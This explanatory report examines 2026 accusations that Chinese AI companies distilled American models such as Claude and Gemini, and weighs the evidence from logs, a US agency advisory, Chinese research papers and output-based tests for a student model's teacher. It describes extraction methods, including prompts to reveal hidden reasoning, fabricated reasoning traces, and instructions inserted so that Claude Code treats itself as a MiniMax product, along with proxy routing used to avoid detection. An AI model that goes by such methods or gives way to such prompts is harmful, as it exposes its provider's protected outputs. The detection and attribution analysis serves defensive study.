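On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The attackers told it to keep its "thinking content" in the same language as the user's question, apparently to collect full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. The report attributes such attacks to researchers and private companies around the world but doesn't name any of them. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted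 Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) notes that the report is Google's assessment of threats to its own products.

At about the same time, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a US House committee. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, the memo says that DeepSeek employees wrote software to query American models automatically and collect the replies for distillation. It also says that accounts associated with those employees reached the models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI based the router claim on an internal review. Neither claim connects the outputs to a particular DeepSeek model, but OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek partly trained R1 on ChatGPT, according to FDD's think-tank brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its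 Intellectual Property* (2026).

The most detailed claims are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Accused | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written reasoning, grades for answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
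| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for only about 1% of these exchanges.

Anthropic made a larger claim in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Freifeld (2026) reported the letter's contents for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

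### From an account to a company

The activity of a single account may look ordinary. The Alibaba figures come to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a programmer who uses Claude at work could easily reach. According to Anthropic, coordination between accounts reveals a campaign. An approximate example prompt in its February post asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, someone is probably building a training set.

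Identifying who sent the requests is harder. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the requests came through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Lawfare lists professors, students, programmers and resellers among the people who pay for resold access. The number of fraudulent accounts therefore can't be taken as the number of distillers. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

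Outsiders can check very little of this. They can look up MiniMax's product plans and the release dates of Claude models, but not the metadata, the payment records or the full set of prompts. Some striking details mean little without the prompts. For example, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so the move suggests distillation only if the content of the requests already suggested it.

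Just Security argues that OpenAI's memo corroborates Anthropic's account of DeepSeek. The memo does so to some extent, because each company sees the traffic on its own service. But both compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, so the two companies may not have identified DeepSeek independently. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported.

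### From collected text to a trained model

Even if Anthropic identified the right companies, their staff could have had reasons other than distillation to query Claude. Developers routinely compare their models with competitors' on benchmarks, which can take thousands of questions. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that automated detection can mistake such work for distillation. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against criteria. Anthropic interprets the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning, but a developer might use the same grades only to measure a model's progress.

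Other prompts are harder to explain as innocent use. DeepSeek's accounts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it step by step. This can produce reasoning traces for training a student model when the provider hides the real ones.

How a company used Claude also affects whether a test on its finished model could confirm the accusation. If the company trained directly on Claude's replies, the model may carry a trace of them. Rawat and colleagues' student models showed one after 32 examples, so 150,000 exchanges could be more than enough, unless the developer mixed them with far more text from elsewhere. But Anthropic says that distillers also use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A student model trained on those tasks, or on Claude's grades, learns from its own answers, so a test for Claude's wording could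 be negative even if the accusation were true.

A provider could help close this gap because its logs may contain the exact questions the accused company asked and the replies it received. Chen and Du's shadow-model test and the most sensitive watermark tests need these records. If the accused company publishes its weights, the provider could run these tests and release the results. In its February post, Anthropic reported no such test on any of the three companies' models.

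### The American agencies' advisory

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Among other things, it claims that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi-K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2.

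Logs alone can't establish these claims about training, and the agencies don't explain how they know which data went into which model. Some of their details also appear in Anthropic's February post, including the prompts for imagined reasoning and MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The advisory is therefore not fully independent of the companies' accusations, although it covers more companies and models.

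According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list can't be a correct account of how DeepSeek trained the original R1, because their advisory dates R1 to early 2025 and the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out later. In May 2025, CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* still named Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 as examples of the most advanced systems. The agencies may have had later versions in mind, since DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, or they may have combined several periods of collection.

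Some entries don't imply improper access. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download, so the company could have run it on its own computers without opening an account. The advisory also reports that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Heavy use by MiniMax staff would appear in the logs of that work whether or not the company trained on the results.

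According to the advisory, MiniMax inserted instructions intended to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. If this worked and MiniMax trained on the replies, the student would have learned to give MiniMax's name instead of Claude's, and a test that relies on a model naming its teacher would fail.

The agencies' recommendations could interfere with other tests. They advise providers to secretly alter their replies to suspected distillers. SecureWorld lists the suggested changes, which include shallower reasoning, different routes to a correct answer and variations in style. A tester who later collects the teacher's ordinary replies would be comparing the student with text it wasn't trained on. Rawat and colleagues had this problem when a prompt template changed the teacher's style. Only a provider that kept the altered replies could still test the student on them.

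The advisory also says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that awareness is a weaker claim than direction, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

### What developers wrote themselves

Documents can settle whether a developer used another model's outputs, because the developer says so. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the results, which include three research projects:

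- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the replies before training smaller Qwen models on them.
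- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents.

These papers are better evidence of training than any of the logs, but they concern particular research models. Alibaba's paper shows that some of the company's staff trained Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs in 2025. It doesn't show that Alibaba did the same for its main commercial models or used false accounts to query Claude in 2026. The university's paper shows even less about Alibaba, because anyone can download Qwen2.5-72B and train it.

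A company that hides its use of a rival's model is unlikely to publish a paper about it, so a collection of documents mostly shows practices that developers considered acceptable. The Chinese government documents in the review encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

### Replies from China, and how much distillation matters

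Some replies flatly deny the accusations. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web, which also reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander". TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* quotes another denial, in which the embassy said Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

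Chinese officials gave a different answer in talks with the US Commerce Department in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Their description of the technique is correct, and the American companies agree with it. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models. But the answer doesn't address the claims about false accounts and hidden routes.

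Whether distillation took place is a separate question from whether it was legal. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says the companies regard the reported campaigns as breaches of contract. Toner also raises the possibility that recreating a competitor's training data by distillation could count as improperly acquiring a trade secret.

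People who accept that distillation happens still disagree about how much it contributes. The September advisory calls it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason their models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner found strong evidence of distillation but considered it unlikely to be the main factor, and wrote that public information doesn't show how significant it is.

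To measure how much text collected from another model contributed to a new one, someone would have to train the new model with and without that text and compare the two. Only the developer could do this for a commercial model. Neither the number of exchanges nor a resemblance between the models can settle the question. A million replies may add little if the developer already has similar data, while a few thousand could teach a valuable skill.

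### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Anyone can examine an open-weight model, but not logs. Rawat and colleagues applied their likelihood test to models whose possible teachers were unknown. The test checks whether a suspect model assigns a higher probability to a teacher's text than an earlier version of the suspect did. They call the results a "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions".

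The clearest result was for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Of the nine candidates, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on both collections of questions, well ahead of the next. The reference model was QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba released in November 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Alibaba released QwQ-32B in March, so Alibaba could have trained on R1's text between its two releases.

Three of the candidates, GPT-OSS-120B and two Claude Opus models, came out after QwQ-32B, so it can't have been trained on their outputs, but they are still useful as controls. If QwQ-32B had only become better at predicting long reasoning in general, GPT-OSS's reasoning traces should have become easier for it to predict too, but R1 scored far higher. The test was less able to rule out other teachers. Among the candidates available in time, only R1 displayed its full reasoning, so o1 might have ranked low even if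 Alibaba had used it. Training on R1 wouldn't imply secret access, because its weights were public.

For DeepSeek-R1, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. This is compatible with DeepSeek having used either, or with both DeepSeek and Alibaba having used o1. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older than R1. V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, would be a closer match. But V3 came out after o1 and might already have been trained on o1's text, so using it as the reference could hide o1's influence on R1.

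R1 also had a very high score on the side test for o1's unusual characters, as did OpenAI's GPT-OSS models.

| Model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four students known to have learned from o1 | Their own earlier weights | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-2 XL | 0.510 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |

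R1's score is about 13 times the highest score of a known o1 student, but that ratio doesn't measure how much stronger the evidence is. The score for GPT-OSS-120B falls from 0.831 to 0.321 when only the reference changes, so much of the higher score may come from the distance between the model and its reference. The controls' references all came from a neighbouring generation of the same family, and none was as remote as GPT-2 XL, so nobody knows what an independent model would score against a reference that remote. Scoring one of the Llama controls against GPT-2 XL would be a useful check.

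The main test, which ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest for GPT-OSS, is even less informative. Rawat and colleagues included the case mainly to show how the method behaves when no good reference exists.

One of the six authors, Bob Rotsted, works at OpenAI, and the team received gifts from OpenAI, Apple and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation, so it has a stake in the result for R1. But the paper also raises the possibility that OpenAI's own open-weight models learned from Chinese ones, which does not serve the company's interests. The researchers have published their code, and R1, QwQ and GPT-OSS are all open-weight, so others can repeat these tests with different references and candidates.

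### Cases where the teacher is known

The best way to check output evidence is to test it on a model whose developer has named the teacher. Rawat and colleagues tested seven such models, all public students of R1. Nobody disputed their origin, so they show which kinds of output evidence would have given the right answer. With ten candidates, a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

| Evidence | How often it identified R1 |
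|---|---|
| Word sequences shared with each candidate | 33% |
| The same, corrected with a reference model | 100% |
| Probability of each candidate's text, corrected with a reference model | 97% of rank-by-rank comparisons; all seven students |
| The same, using only R1's final answers | None of the students |

Shared wording was misleading until the researchers corrected it with a reference model. The corrected comparison has the advantage of needing only text, but it was much less reliable on the 19 students the researchers had trained themselves. It identified GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher of only about one in six of that model's students, while the probability test was right every time. R1's wording may be easier to recognise.

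Characteristic phrases can help identify the model a student was distilled from, but some models use them much more often than others. Rawat and colleagues looked for a characteristic phrase or heading in 200 answers from each of three models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers, and QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. A developer can suppress such habits by changing the prompt it gives the teacher, so a student that lacks them may still have been distilled from that teacher.

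R1's students are easier cases than most disputed models. Their developers used one main teacher, didn't hide it, and trained on reasoning that anyone could reproduce. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B is closer to ordinary practice, because its developers trained it on programming data from several reasoning models, including R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, with prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini. The likelihood test still found a teacher-specific signal when the researchers gave the model mathematics questions. But Qwen3-235B-A22B wasn't among the ten candidate teachers, so even a correct identification of R1 would have given only part of the model's training history.

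The papers in the Reuters review could provide harder tests. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University model was trained on answers from o1, which does not show its full reasoning, and GPT-4o mini had translated some of those answers. If the university model's weights are available, a tester could check whether the usual methods identify o1, GPT-4o mini or neither.
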